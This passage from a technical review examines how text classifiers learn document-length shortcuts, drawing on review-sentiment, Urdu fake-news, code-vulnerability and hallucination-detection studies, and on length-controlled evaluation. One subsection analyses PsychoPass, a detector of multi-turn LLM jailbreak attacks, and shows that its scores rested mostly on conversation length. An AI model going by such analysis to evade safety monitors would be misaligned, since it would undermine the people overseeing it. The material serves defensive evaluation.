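The objection that this experiment is trivial is largely right for the fully separated datasets. Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed every document that could have shown length to be unreliable, so the model relied on length, as any good learner would. The 0% scores show that RoBERTa can find and apply a length rule even after pretraining on a huge body of text. They don't show that transformers are especially prone to relying on length.

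The results with partial overlap are more informative because they show that a length cue can considerably lower test accuracy even when it is much weaker than content and adds almost nothing in training. At 80% overlap, length alone predicts at most 60% of the training labels correctly, while content predicts about 95%. Length can improve on content only for reviews outside the shared range, which make up at most about 20% of the training set. Content already predicts about 95% of these correctly, so length adds at most about one percentage point of training accuracy. Yet on Amazon, Reverse-test accuracy fell by 17 points compared with the control.

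Part of the objection still applies because the cut-offs were sharp. The Amazon training set with 80% overlap has no negative reviews below 40 tokens and no positive ones above 200, so length alone still determines the label in those ranges. The best strategy on the training data would ignore content there. On Yelp, RoBERTa relied on length less than that strategy would.

Natural length differences are usually more gradual. Baillargeon and colleagues came closer to them by training their LSTM on random sequences whose lengths followed a normal distribution within each class. At 80% overlap, the classes had average lengths of 10 and 11, both with a standard deviation of 2, so the odds that a sequence of 12 elements belonged to the longer class were only about 1.5 to 1. The LSTM barely beat chance on these data. It came close to the length-only ceiling only at lower overlap, where length is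 stronger evidence of the class.

An overlap of 80% can therefore mean that length is weak evidence for nearly every document, or that it is perfect evidence for a minority of documents and useless for the rest. The LSTM learned almost nothing from the weak evidence, while RoBERTa relied on the perfect evidence enough to lose 17 points on Amazon and 8 on Yelp. The experiments also differed in the networks, the amount of training data and the presence of content, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that developers should look at the whole length distribution of each class. The ratio p₁(n)/p₀(n) at the shortest and longest lengths may matter more than the overlap.

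### When training goes beyond the best strategy

The log-odds argument describes an ideal learner with unlimited data. General research on shortcuts suggests that real networks can rely on an easy cue more than that learner would. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) considers tasks in which the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so a shortcut adds no information. Models trained in the usual way still rely on shortcuts in these tasks. The paper attributes this to the way gradient-based training maximises margins, the distances between examples and the decision boundary. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in answers that are already right, and the model can easily increase its confidence by using a second cue that agrees with the label.

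How easily a network can extract a feature also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this the feature's availability and distinguishes it from how well the feature predicts the label. In experiments on synthetic data with two features, linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer created one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes more available when it correlates more strongly with the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple kind of task that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, prioritizes an easy spurious feature over the harder pattern that defines the label.

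None of these four papers studied length, so their results apply to it only if transformers can easily extract it. The one-layer length detector suggests that they can, as does the finding that RoBERTa's encoder layers, trained alone, learned a rule based only on length.

### When length and content predict equally well

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences in which two features predicted the label equally well. One was linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was a surface feature, such as whether the sentence exceeds a certain length. They then tested the models on sentences in which the two features predicted different labels.

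They compared the standard RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, with 12 models they had pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The 12 models mostly classified by surface features, while RoBERTa-base used linguistic features more often. Length was an exception among the surface features, because most of the models classified by the linguistic feature instead, even when no training sentence separated the two. The same models had a strong bias toward classifying by whether a sentence was in title case.

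This result is consistent with the review experiments. In the study by Warstadt and colleagues, both features predicted the label perfectly, so either one fit the training data equally well and the outcome depended on the tendencies of the pretrained model. In the altered review data, length predicted the label perfectly but sentiment, at least as RoBERTa reads it, did not, so length fit the training data better. Together, the experiments suggest that RoBERTa has no strong built-in preference for length but will use it when it improves the fit to the training data.

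Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set with counterexamples, sentences that contradict the surface feature. Models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the linguistic feature. In one task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 in 10,000 sentences. Without counterexamples, the surface feature gives infinite log-odds for a label. If one training sentence in a thousand contradicts it, the odds fall to about 999 to 1, which strong evidence from content can outweigh. Baillargeon and Lamontagne's cut-offs left no counterexamples outside the shared range, so their results may overstate the damage in real data, where at least a few documents usually have an atypical length for their class.

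In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on large language models learning a task from examples in a prompt. They showed 16 examples to two versions of GPT-3, and in every example the intended label agreed with a second feature. They then tested the models on 1,200 inputs in which the label and the feature disagreed. For reviews, both versions generally followed sentiment rather than length. For toxic comments, neither showed a clear preference. On inference and question answering, the base model tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions kept to the intended task.

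A possible explanation is that content gave stronger evidence for some tasks than for others. Language models recognise sentiment easily, so length adds little. Inference is harder, and the base model may have had only weak evidence about the intended label. By the log-odds argument, a cue of fixed strength should change more decisions when the other evidence is weak. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation, and instruction training may have helped simply because it included similar tasks.

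### Length cues in small samples

Schoch and Ji tested whether a few examples can teach a model a length shortcut. They used seven two-class datasets: four for inference, two for detecting paraphrases and one for sentiment. Their five models had between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters and included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The 16 examples in each prompt were the longest of one class and the shortest of the other. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on 200 examples chosen the same way, and they repeated both procedures with randomly chosen examples.

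For evaluation, they left the validation documents unchanged and sorted them by length into six bins of equal size. They measured accuracy separately for each class in each bin and averaged it over four trials. A length shortcut would make accuracy fall with length in the class whose training examples were short and rise in the class whose training examples were long. If long documents were just harder to classify, accuracy would fall with length in both classes.

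Schoch and Ji found signs of a length shortcut after both prompting and fine-tuning. Their main results come from HANS, an inference dataset, and PAWS-X, a paraphrase dataset, both designed to be difficult. In PAWS-X, for instance, even sentences with different meanings share most of their words. The content therefore probably provides only weak evidence for the label, which may explain why length had a clear effect here, whereas Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 relied more on sentiment than on length.

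They then varied three factors:

- **Number of examples.** With between 2 and 32 examples in the prompt, the bias generally appeared at around 8 and usually grew as they added more. The length gap did not cause this growth, because it shrank slightly as they moved further in from the extremes. On PAWS-X, it fell from 59 words with 2 examples to 54 with 32.
- **Size of the length gap.** Schoch and Ji also drew examples from the longest and shortest quarter, half or three quarters of each class. (The paper prints these shares as 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75%, but the average lengths only make sense as fractions.) Larger gaps produced a stronger bias. The smallest gap that still produced one was on HANS. Schoch and Ji describe it as about 3 tokens, but their own averages put it between 1.6 and 2.3.
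- **Model size.** Four models from the OPT family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, showed no consistent trend. The strength of the bias depended on the combination of model and dataset.

The small gap on HANS is less surprising given that its sentences are short and similar in length. Even the extremes differed by only 12 to 14 words, so two words are a much larger share of that spread than they would be among product reviews. Schoch and Ji did not test any model above 8 billion parameters. They believe their results extend to larger models, but the OPT comparison shows no trend from which to predict how strong the bias would be.

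They also tried to undo the bias from fine-tuning by adding 16 examples to the prompts of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. In one condition the examples had the opposite length difference from the fine-tuning data, and in the other they were a random sample. The random examples counteracted the bias. The reversed examples overcorrected and taught the models the opposite length rule, so the accuracy pattern across the bins flipped.

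## What goes wrong when document lengths change

How a classifier with a length shortcut fails can depend on how the new documents' lengths differ from those in training. It may do no better than guessing, get nearly everything wrong, or keep almost the same score even though it no longer distinguishes the classes.

### One length rule on four test sets

Take a classifier that labels every review longer than 100 tokens negative and every other review positive. Let a be the share of negative reviews longer than 100 tokens, and b the same share among positive reviews. The classifier is right about long negative reviews and short positive ones, so with equally large classes

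accuracy = ½ [a + (1 − b)]

Few real classifiers use length alone. Suppose a second classifier correctly labels the 60% of reviews whose wording is clear and applies the length rule to the other 40%. If the unclear reviews have the same distribution of lengths as the rest, the second classifier's accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × the accuracy of the length rule.

| Test set | Long negative reviews (a) | Long positive reviews (b) | Length rule alone | Wording and length |
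|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lengths as in training | 90% | 10% | 90% | 96% |
| Equal lengths in both classes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed lengths | 10% | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| All reviews long | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

When half the reviews are negative, equal lengths and all-long reviews give the same accuracy but different errors. With equal lengths, the length rule mislabels half of each class. When all reviews are long, it labels everything negative, so it mislabels every positive review and its accuracy equals the share of negative reviews. On a website where 80% of reviews are negative, it would score 80%, and a developer might not notice the problem.

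With classes of equal size, the length rule scores below 50% only if b is larger than a, meaning the length difference has reversed. Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained RoBERTa models on fully separated reviews, and the models' results on the Gap-test, the original test set and the Reverse-test were much like the first three rows of the table. None of these tests put all the reviews on one side of the cut-off.

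Ordinary changes can shift document lengths. A news classifier trained on wire reports may be applied to a magazine whose articles are all long. A new template may add an 80-token legal notice to every document and push the short ones over the threshold. Lowering the input cap to save computing time causes the opposite shift. The cut-off in the altered Yelp reviews was 127 tokens, so a model that learned this rule would label every review positive if inputs were capped at 100 tokens. Insurance files are also short in their first months, whatever their outcome.

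The length difference between classes reverses only if something affects the classes differently, such as a change of source. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists average lengths for four Urdu fake-news corpora. In three, human-written fake items average 1.25 to 3.1 times the length of true ones. In the fourth, they are shorter, averaging 134 tokens against 198 for true items.

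People can also lengthen or shorten a text without changing its meaning, so attackers may be able to evade a security classifier that relies on length.

### Problems that appear before any shift

A length shortcut inflates test scores even while document lengths stay the same, which can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Suppose a third classifier ignores length and gets 92% of reviews right on all four test sets. On an ordinary held-out test, the classifier that uses both wording and length scores 96%. A developer who chooses it for its higher score gets a model that is 12 points less accurate than the third classifier when lengths are equal and 28 points less accurate when they reverse.

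An experiment by Baillargeon and colleagues shows how this could happen with real reviews. They trained a second LSTM on their Amazon data with no overlap in length, adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. It scored 89.6% on the Gap-test and 76.6% on the original test set, against 100% and 53.2% for the LSTM without the penalty. A developer who only had data like the training set would see scores like those on the Gap-test and would choose the LSTM without the penalty, which does 23 points worse on ordinary reviews.

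The shortcut also makes word-level explanations misleading. Many explanation methods score each word by its contribution to the prediction, for example by deleting it and measuring the change in output. In the one-layer length detector described earlier, deleting any word from a 92-token document changes the output by about 0.014. Deleting a word from a 500-token document does not change the output, because the document is still long. A tool that lists the ten most important words will still list ten, without showing that length decided the label. Such a list would be useless or misleading to an insurer looking for risk factors.

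### A jailbreak detector that relied on conversation length

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, estimated how much of a detector's performance came from conversation length, measured in turns. (A turn is one message and its reply.) They studied jailbreak attacks in which one language model tries, over several turns, to get another to produce harmful content. Their system, PsychoPass, embeds each message and treats the conversation as a path through the embedding space. It uses features of the path, such as its total length and average step size, to predict whether the attack succeeds. The classifiers are logistic regression and gradient boosting rather than transformers.

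Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 attacks and limited each to eight turns. Failed attacks always ran to the limit, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random successful attack above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving the number of turns out of the features did not lower the score, because the path gets longer with every turn and its length served as a substitute for the turn count.

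Ozmen and Majumdar then equalised the conversations at six turns, which left 2,926 of them. AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and the type of embedding. To estimate the contribution of length, they assumed that the evidence in each class follows a normal distribution. Under this assumption

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.700 to d = 0.74. If length and the shape of the path give independent evidence, their squared distances add up. Length then accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35², or about 95% of the total.

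This percentage is only a rough estimate because failed attacks all have exactly eight turns, so their lengths are not normally distributed. The two sets of conversations also differ in more than length. Based on the success rates that Ozmen and Majumdar report, the equalised set contains nearly all the failed attacks but only about 640 of the 5,240 successful ones, because most successful attacks succeeded before the sixth turn. Attacks that succeed late may be harder to tell from failures even when length plays no part.

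The equalised score is still more relevant for an early warning system, because all ongoing conversations scored after two turns have the same length, whatever their outcome will be. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.609 using only the first two turns of the equalised conversations.

### The Urdu fake-news case

Haroon's July 2026 study comes closest to showing a length shortcut that fails on a new source without anyone having deliberately manipulated the training data. Its first corpus is Ax-to-Grind, which contains 5,030 true and 5,053 fake news items (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Ax-to-Grind Urdu*). The true items come from the websites of newspapers and broadcasters such as Jang and BBC Urdu. The fake ones come from other websites and from crowdsourcing, and include captions of fake videos and images. True items average 35 words and fake ones 117.

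The second corpus, Notri-Fact, has 6,677 real and 6,711 fake articles, and both classes average 160 to 170 words. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on each corpus and tested it on both.

| Training corpus | Test corpus | Reported F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind (held-out part) | 0.929 | 92.9% |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact (held-out part) | 0.954 | 95.3% |
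| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 0.005 | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 0.771 | 77.3% |

Haroon thinks the model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles fake because it had learned to label long texts fake, and all of these articles counted as long. This matches the last row of the four-condition table, and the accuracy of 50.1% is consistent with it. Haroon argues that training on Notri-Fact worked better because its classes have similar lengths, so the model had to use content.

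The lengths make this explanation plausible. Only a tenth of Ax-to-Grind items have more than 193 tokens. If Notri-Fact has the same ratio of tokens to words, its average article has about 210 tokens. Most of its articles would then be as long as the longest Ax-to-Grind items, which are probably nearly all fake. In that range, length could be strong evidence that an item is fake, even if the two classes overlap a lot at shorter lengths.

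Ali and colleagues had already seen the same kind of collapse. They trained classifiers based on XLM-RoBERTa on Ax-to-Grind and GPT-4o paraphrases of its items, then tested them on two other corpora of long Urdu articles. The classifiers labelled nearly all the articles fake, and Ali and colleagues suspected that length was the cause. One of the test corpora is the one in which fake articles are shorter than true ones. Journalists wrote its fake articles by altering true ones while keeping the journalistic tone. The reversed length difference didn't help or hurt the classifiers, presumably because even its fake articles are far longer than the true items in Ax-to-Grind.

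The collapse therefore isn't specific to Notri-Fact. But both studies used the same training corpus, so its other weaknesses affect both. Ali and colleagues also got worse results than Haroon in the reverse direction. They describe the predictions of one model trained on long articles and tested on Ax-to-Grind as somewhat random. Haroon's 0.771 may therefore be due as much to similarities between Ax-to-Grind and Notri-Fact as to balanced lengths.

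### Problems with the Urdu evidence

The 0.005 that Haroon reports as a macro F1 is the score for the real class alone, as the other figures confirm. The model labelled only 38 articles real, and for 50.1% of all its answers to be right, about 17 of them must really have been real. The F1 for the real class is then

2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) = 0.005

The F1 for the fake class is 0.667, so the macro F1 is about 0.34. (The reported precision of 0.250 doesn't fit these counts either. It would fit a model that labelled every article fake.)

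The mistake matters because Haroon uses the figure as evidence for a length shortcut. Haroon argues that an ordinary failure to generalise would give an F1 of about 0.50, and that only a single rule unrelated to meaning could give 0.005. But a true macro F1 of 0.005 would mean that nearly every answer was wrong. A length shortcut can't cause that in a corpus whose classes have equal lengths, where it scores about 50%. The corrected value of 0.34 is what a model gets by giving every article the same label, which it may do for many reasons.

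Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, report a similar collapse but explain it differently. They trained BERT on ISOT, an English corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters. The model scored 0.999 on held-out ISOT articles, but on a second corpus its accuracy was 0.548 and its macro F1 was 0.354. A model that always predicts the same class has a macro F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is that class's share of the articles. This is 0.354 for p = 0.548, so this model was also giving almost every article the same label. Kishi and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise the writing style of the news sources.

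Style could also explain the Urdu collapse. The true and fake items in Ax-to-Grind come from different kinds of source, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.860 on them. Format is another possibility, since Ali and colleagues describe Ax-to-Grind's items as headlines, while each Notri-Fact text joins a headline to its article's body. A model might have learned that a bare headline is real and that running text is fake. This rule would also make it label nearly all of Notri-Fact fake, and shortening an article's body would not necessarily turn it into a headline.

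Haroon tried to isolate the effect of length by cutting all Ax-to-Grind texts to 50 words and training a new model on them. F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.922, and Haroon concludes that length had inflated the original score only marginally. But the cap doesn't remove the length difference, because real items average 35 words and many fake ones still have 50. A rule such as "more than 45 words means fake" gives every item the same label before and after the cut. We therefore can't tell from the small drop how much the model relied on length. The drop also corresponds to only about 14 of the roughly 2,000 test items and comes from a single run.

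Neither Haroon nor Ali and colleagues shortened the test articles, so length remains a plausible but unproven cause. Shortening the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and rerunning the original model without retraining it would test this. If the model labels texts by length, many of its predictions should change from fake to real, for both true and fake articles, but most should stay the same if it relies on style. An easier first check would be to see whether the 38 articles that it labelled real were unusually short.

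### The English and sarcasm transfers

Haroon ran the same kind of experiment on two English fake-news corpora and two sarcasm corpora, and concluded that length shortcuts are part of a general problem. These results support that conclusion much more weakly than the Urdu results do.

The English corpora are ISOT and WELFake, which combines articles from four sources. Fake articles in WELFake average 893 words and real ones 679, while in ISOT the averages are 429 and 395. Haroon reports an F1 of 0.006 for the model trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, and 0.251 for the opposite direction. Accuracy was about 50% in both directions. At that accuracy, with classes of roughly equal size, macro F1 can't fall much below a third, so these figures can't be macro F1 either.

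Haroon thinks the length difference in WELFake probably contributed to the first collapse. But the models received at most 256 tokens of each article, and the average article has 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT. Most articles in both classes must have filled the whole input, so there was little length difference to learn. Publisher style, which Haroon also mentions, better explains the failure of the model trained on ISOT. It less easily explains why the model trained on WELFake failed on ISOT, since Kishi and colleagues found that BERT models trained on two other corpora scored 0.816 and 0.961 on ISOT.

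Haroon studied sarcasm detection using 4,601 tweets, averaging about 14 words, and 9,386 debate forum posts, averaging 49. Haroon reports that a model trained on the tweets gave virtually all the forum posts the same label, with an F1 of 0.004, and attributes this to the difference in length between the corpora. But ironic and non-ironic tweets have almost the same average length (13.8 and 13.7 words), so the training data contained no length rule to learn. A collapse on longer texts would need another explanation, such as the absence of forum posts from the training data.

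It is also unclear whether this run took place. In one passage, Haroon writes that several independent attempts all ended in collapse. Elsewhere in the same paper, Haroon attributes the missing result to a technical error that kept the run from finishing, and predicts a collapse from the difference in length.

Haroon's model was also tested in the opposite direction, trained on forum posts and tested on tweets. Sarcastic forum posts average 42 words and the others 56, so the model could have learned that short posts are sarcastic. It would then have labelled nearly all the tweets sarcastic and got 48% of them right. It got 64.0% right, not far below the 68.5% of a model trained on tweets. A moderate length difference between the classes in the training data therefore doesn't always make accuracy collapse, even when almost all the new texts are shorter than the training texts.

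## Tests that leave the documents unchanged

An analyst who suspects a length shortcut can look for it without editing any documents. The simplest tests need only the length and label of each document, while the others also need the classifier's scores. (Testing on a dataset from another source requires no editing either, but as the Urdu experiments showed, too much changes at once.)

### Length distributions by class

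The analyst first plots the length distribution of each class. The overlap formula then gives the best accuracy that length alone can reach. The analyst can also present the same data by sorting the documents into length groups and computing the share of positive documents in each.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, compared short and long functions in PrimeVul, a dataset of functions (named blocks of program code) labelled by whether they contain a security flaw. They split the 184,427 training functions into five length groups of about equal size. In the shortest group, with up to 79 tokens, 0.27% of the functions were vulnerable. In the longest group, with more than 660 tokens, the share was 9.38%, which is 34 times as high. In three similar datasets, this ratio was between 6 and 13.

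Grouping documents by length is safer than computing a single correlation between length and label. If the positive documents were both the shortest and the longest in a collection, the correlation could be zero even though many labels could be predicted from length. Bian and colleagues counted every token, but CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on program code, reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, so the length distributions are worth plotting both before and after truncation.

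### A length-only baseline

A length-only baseline is a classifier that receives only each document's length. The analyst scores it on the same test set and with the same metric as the real classifier. Accuracy would be misleading on PrimeVul, because only 695 of the 25,911 test functions are vulnerable and a detector that flagged no functions would be 97% accurate. Bian and colleagues therefore used AUROC. Ranking the functions from longest to shortest gave 0.813, while a fine-tuned CodeBERT reached 0.836. The F1 scores were also close, at about 0.21 for length and 0.225 for CodeBERT.

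Researchers who try to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by language models, also use length alone as a baseline. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) reports that answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the HaluEval benchmark, 0.74 on a second benchmark and 0.56 on a third. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on HaluEval would therefore be slightly worse than counting tokens. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 measures of a model's uncertainty with a plain token count, to see whether the measures add anything to length.

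The analyst can plot the distributions and compute the baseline without running the classifier, so the results are the same for every classifier tested on those data. A strong baseline therefore does not show that a particular classifier uses length. CodeBERT's 0.836 might come from the code's content, its length, or both. A weak baseline does not rule out the shortcut either, because the classifier may have learned it from other data. The RoBERTa model that Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained on altered Amazon reviews classified by length alone, although length is nearly useless for classifying the original test set.

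### Accuracy by class and length

The analyst tests the classifier itself by sorting the test documents into length bins and computing its accuracy for each class in each bin. Suppose a test set has three bins, each with 100 negative and 100 positive reviews.

| Length | Negative reviews labelled correctly | Positive reviews labelled correctly | Overall accuracy | All reviews labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
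| Short | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 75% | 70 of 200 |
| Medium | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75% | 100 of 200 |
| Long | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% | 130 of 200 |

The classifier assigns the negative label to almost twice as many long reviews as short ones. Overall accuracy is still the same in every bin, because gains on long negative reviews exactly cancel losses on long positive ones. A chart of overall accuracy would therefore not show the effect of length. In their experiments, Schoch and Ji looked for accuracy rising on one class and falling on the other.

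Unequal class sizes within bins can make a classifier that relies on length seem better at classifying short and long reviews. If the short bin held 160 positive and 40 negative reviews, and the long bin held 40 positive and 160 negative, the same classifier would score 84% in each of those bins and 75% in the middle bin.

A correlation between errors and length has the same weakness as overall accuracy. In the example, the error rate is 25% at every length, so this correlation is zero. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) reports such correlations for two detectors that flag invented details in the commands an AI agent sends to other software. One detector reads the agent's internal states, and its errors had a correlation of no more than 0.091 with any output feature examined. The other is a separate model that reads the text, and its errors had a correlation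 of 0.173 with the length of the command's contents. These figures alone could not rule out a length shortcut.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also computed AUROC within each quarter of the length distribution. This is more informative because it compares positive and negative examples of roughly similar length, so length differences between the quarters cannot produce a high score. The first detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters, and the second between 0.894 and 0.968.

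This test is less precise when bins are small. The longest tenth of the commands contained only 31 examples, on which the two detectors scored 0.865 and 0.803, with standard deviations of 0.080 and 0.106. The problem is worse for rare classes. If PrimeVul's test set resembles its training set, the shortest of the five groups contains about 14 vulnerable functions, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the accuracy for that class by about seven points.

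The number of alarms in each length group can also mislead. Bian and colleagues used a single alarm threshold for a detector they designed, and 76% of its alarms fell in the group with the longest functions. But that group also contains about 62% of the vulnerable functions in the training set, so even a perfect detector would raise most of its alarms there. The share of harmless functions in each group that trigger an alarm is a better measure.

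### Correlation of score and length within one class

Accuracy changes only when a score crosses the decision threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a detector might give short harmless functions a 5% probability of being vulnerable and long ones 40%, and still label them all correctly. An analyst can find this trend by correlating the scores with length.

Bian and colleagues define length dependence as

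ρ_L = Spearman correlation of L(x) and s(x), over all non-vulnerable test functions x

Here s(x) is the detector's estimated probability that function x is vulnerable, and L(x) is the natural logarithm of its number of tokens. The Spearman correlation compares the functions' ranking by score with their ranking by length. It is 1 if longer functions always get higher scores, −1 if they always get lower ones, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

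They use only non-vulnerable functions because vulnerable ones are longer on average and a good detector should score them higher. Over both classes together, score and length would therefore be correlated even if the detector ignored length. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a perfect detector that gives all vulnerable functions one score and all others a lower one. If p is the share of vulnerable functions and A is the AUROC of length alone, the correlation over both classes is

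√(12 × p × (1 − p)) × (A − ½)

This is about 0.18 for p = 0.027 and A = 0.813, the values in PrimeVul's test set. It would be 0.54 if the classes were the same size, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a length shortcut. This detector's score doesn't vary within the non-vulnerable class.

For the eleven existing neural detectors that Bian and colleagues tested, ρ_L was between 0.58 and 0.91. The difference between the classes can't explain these values, because the calculation excludes it. But a high value doesn't prove that a detector measures length. Long functions may contain more memory operations and other risky code, and a detector that responded only to such code would also give them higher scores. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, with no length input, had a ρ_L of 0.79. Editing functions so that only their length changes separates these explanations more directly.

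A Spearman correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. If the score rose steadily from 0.0100 for the shortest function to 0.0101 for the longest, ρ_L would be 1, although the change could hardly affect any decision. Plotting the average score in each length bin shows how large the effect is. The plot also shows whether the score first rises and then falls with length, a pattern the correlation can miss.

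### Length-matched evaluation

Ordinary AUROC compares every positive document with every negative one, including long positives with short negatives. Length-matched evaluation keeps only comparisons between documents of similar length. A rule based on length can then score little better than chance, so a high score must come from something other than length.

In the version by Bian and colleagues, a vulnerable function i and a non-vulnerable function j form a matched pair if |L(xᵢ) − L(xⱼ)| ≤ 0.05. Because L is a logarithm, this limits the ratio of the lengths to about 5% in either direction. A vulnerable function of 100 tokens is compared only with harmless ones of 96 to 105 tokens, and one of 1,000 tokens with those of 952 to 1,051. Let Pₖ be the set of matched pairs whose vulnerable function belongs to length group k. The score for the group is

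Rₖ = (1/|Pₖ|) × Σ [1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ × 1(sᵢ = sⱼ)], summed over the pairs (i, j) in Pₖ

The function 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Rₖ is therefore the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Length-matched AUROC is the average over the five groups:

length-matched AUROC = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)/5

The table lists results on PrimeVul's test set, except those for three versions of CodeBERT whose training took function length into account. UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, like CodeBERT, are pretrained on code. Vul-LMGNN and TaCCS-DFA combine CodeBERT with a graph of the program's structure, and SVulD learns from vulnerable functions and their repaired versions.

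| Detector | AUROC | Length-matched AUROC | Length dependence (ρ_L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.813 | 0.502 | 1.00 |
| Word frequencies | 0.848 | 0.647 | 0.79 |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 | 0.85 |
| UniXcoder | 0.826 | 0.687 | 0.67 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 | 0.76 |
| CodeT5 | 0.837 | 0.683 | 0.79 |
| Vul-LMGNN | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.91 |
| TaCCS-DFA | 0.826 | 0.568 | 0.84 |
| SVulD (two versions) | 0.850, 0.851 | 0.705, 0.702 | 0.78, 0.81 |

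The length-only rule falls to 0.502, which confirms that the matching works. All the other detectors stay above 0.5, so they do pick up something besides length, but they lose much of their apparent ability. UniXcoder and TaCCS-DFA have the same ordinary AUROC, yet UniXcoder is far better at telling apart functions of similar length. (Bian and colleagues tested the two graph-based detectors on a slightly smaller set of 24,788 functions, which is unlikely to explain so large a difference.)

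Smaller differences are weaker evidence because each length group counts equally, so the roughly 14 vulnerable functions in the shortest group determine a fifth of the final score. Weighting the groups by their number of pairs would make the score more stable, but it would then mostly describe the lengths at which vulnerable functions are common.

Length-matched AUROC measures what a detector can do without length but not how much the detector uses length, so an analyst also needs ρ_L. Adding a large bonus for length to every score would barely change matched AUROC, since both functions in a pair would get nearly the same bonus. For example, when Bian and colleagues gave their own detector, which takes length as a separate input, each function's true length, its matched AUROC was 0.674 and its ρ_L was 0.88. When they instead averaged its output over the same set of reference lengths for every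 function, ρ_L fell to 0.67 but matched AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.675.

### What matching changed for out-of-distribution scores

Matching can reverse a comparison between methods. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tests four scores that use the internal states of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and are meant to flag texts that differ from a reference set of normal ones. Input-D²H measures how the tokens' states spread out and shift between layers. CED-1C compares distances between text embeddings. Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the normal texts fluctuates between layers. Trajectory radius measures a text's distance from the normal texts in nine features that summarise changes across layers.

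Saghir sorted the texts into ten length bins, drew equal numbers of normal and unusual texts from each bin that contained both, and computed AUROC on the texts drawn. The values are averages over five random draws.

| Score | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreak, all texts | Jailbreak, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
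| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

On text-message spam, Input-D²H dropped from the best of the four scores to the worst, and trajectory radius became the best. Input-TV improved greatly on both tasks, which can happen when length pushes a score in the wrong direction. Unusual texts were 2.3 times as long as normal ones in Spam and 3.3 times as long in Jailbreak, so a score that falls with length would rank many of them too low until the lengths were matched.

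On a hate-speech dataset in which both classes had the same average length, matching changed no score by more than 0.04. This fits the idea that length caused the large changes on other datasets. But matching kept 91% of the hate-speech texts, compared with 43% in Jailbreak and 30% in Spam, so the removal of fewer texts could explain part of the difference.

### The costs of matching

Matching discards data. Only 59 texts per class remained in the matched Spam sample for trajectory radius. Sampling equal numbers from each class within bins is especially wasteful when one class is rare. Bian and colleagues discard less because they can pair each vulnerable function with many harmless ones, but they still have to drop vulnerable functions that have no match.

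Keeping only documents from the lengths that both classes share changes the population being tested. Spam messages that are as short as ordinary ones may be harder or easier to recognise than typical spam, so a drop in AUROC can reflect a change in difficulty as well as the loss of the length cue. In HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers contain hallucinations, while about 99% of the longest quarter do. Dahlem and colleagues warn that their length-controlled results for HaluEval therefore rest mainly on answers of intermediate length. The test can't be run if the classes have no lengths in common.

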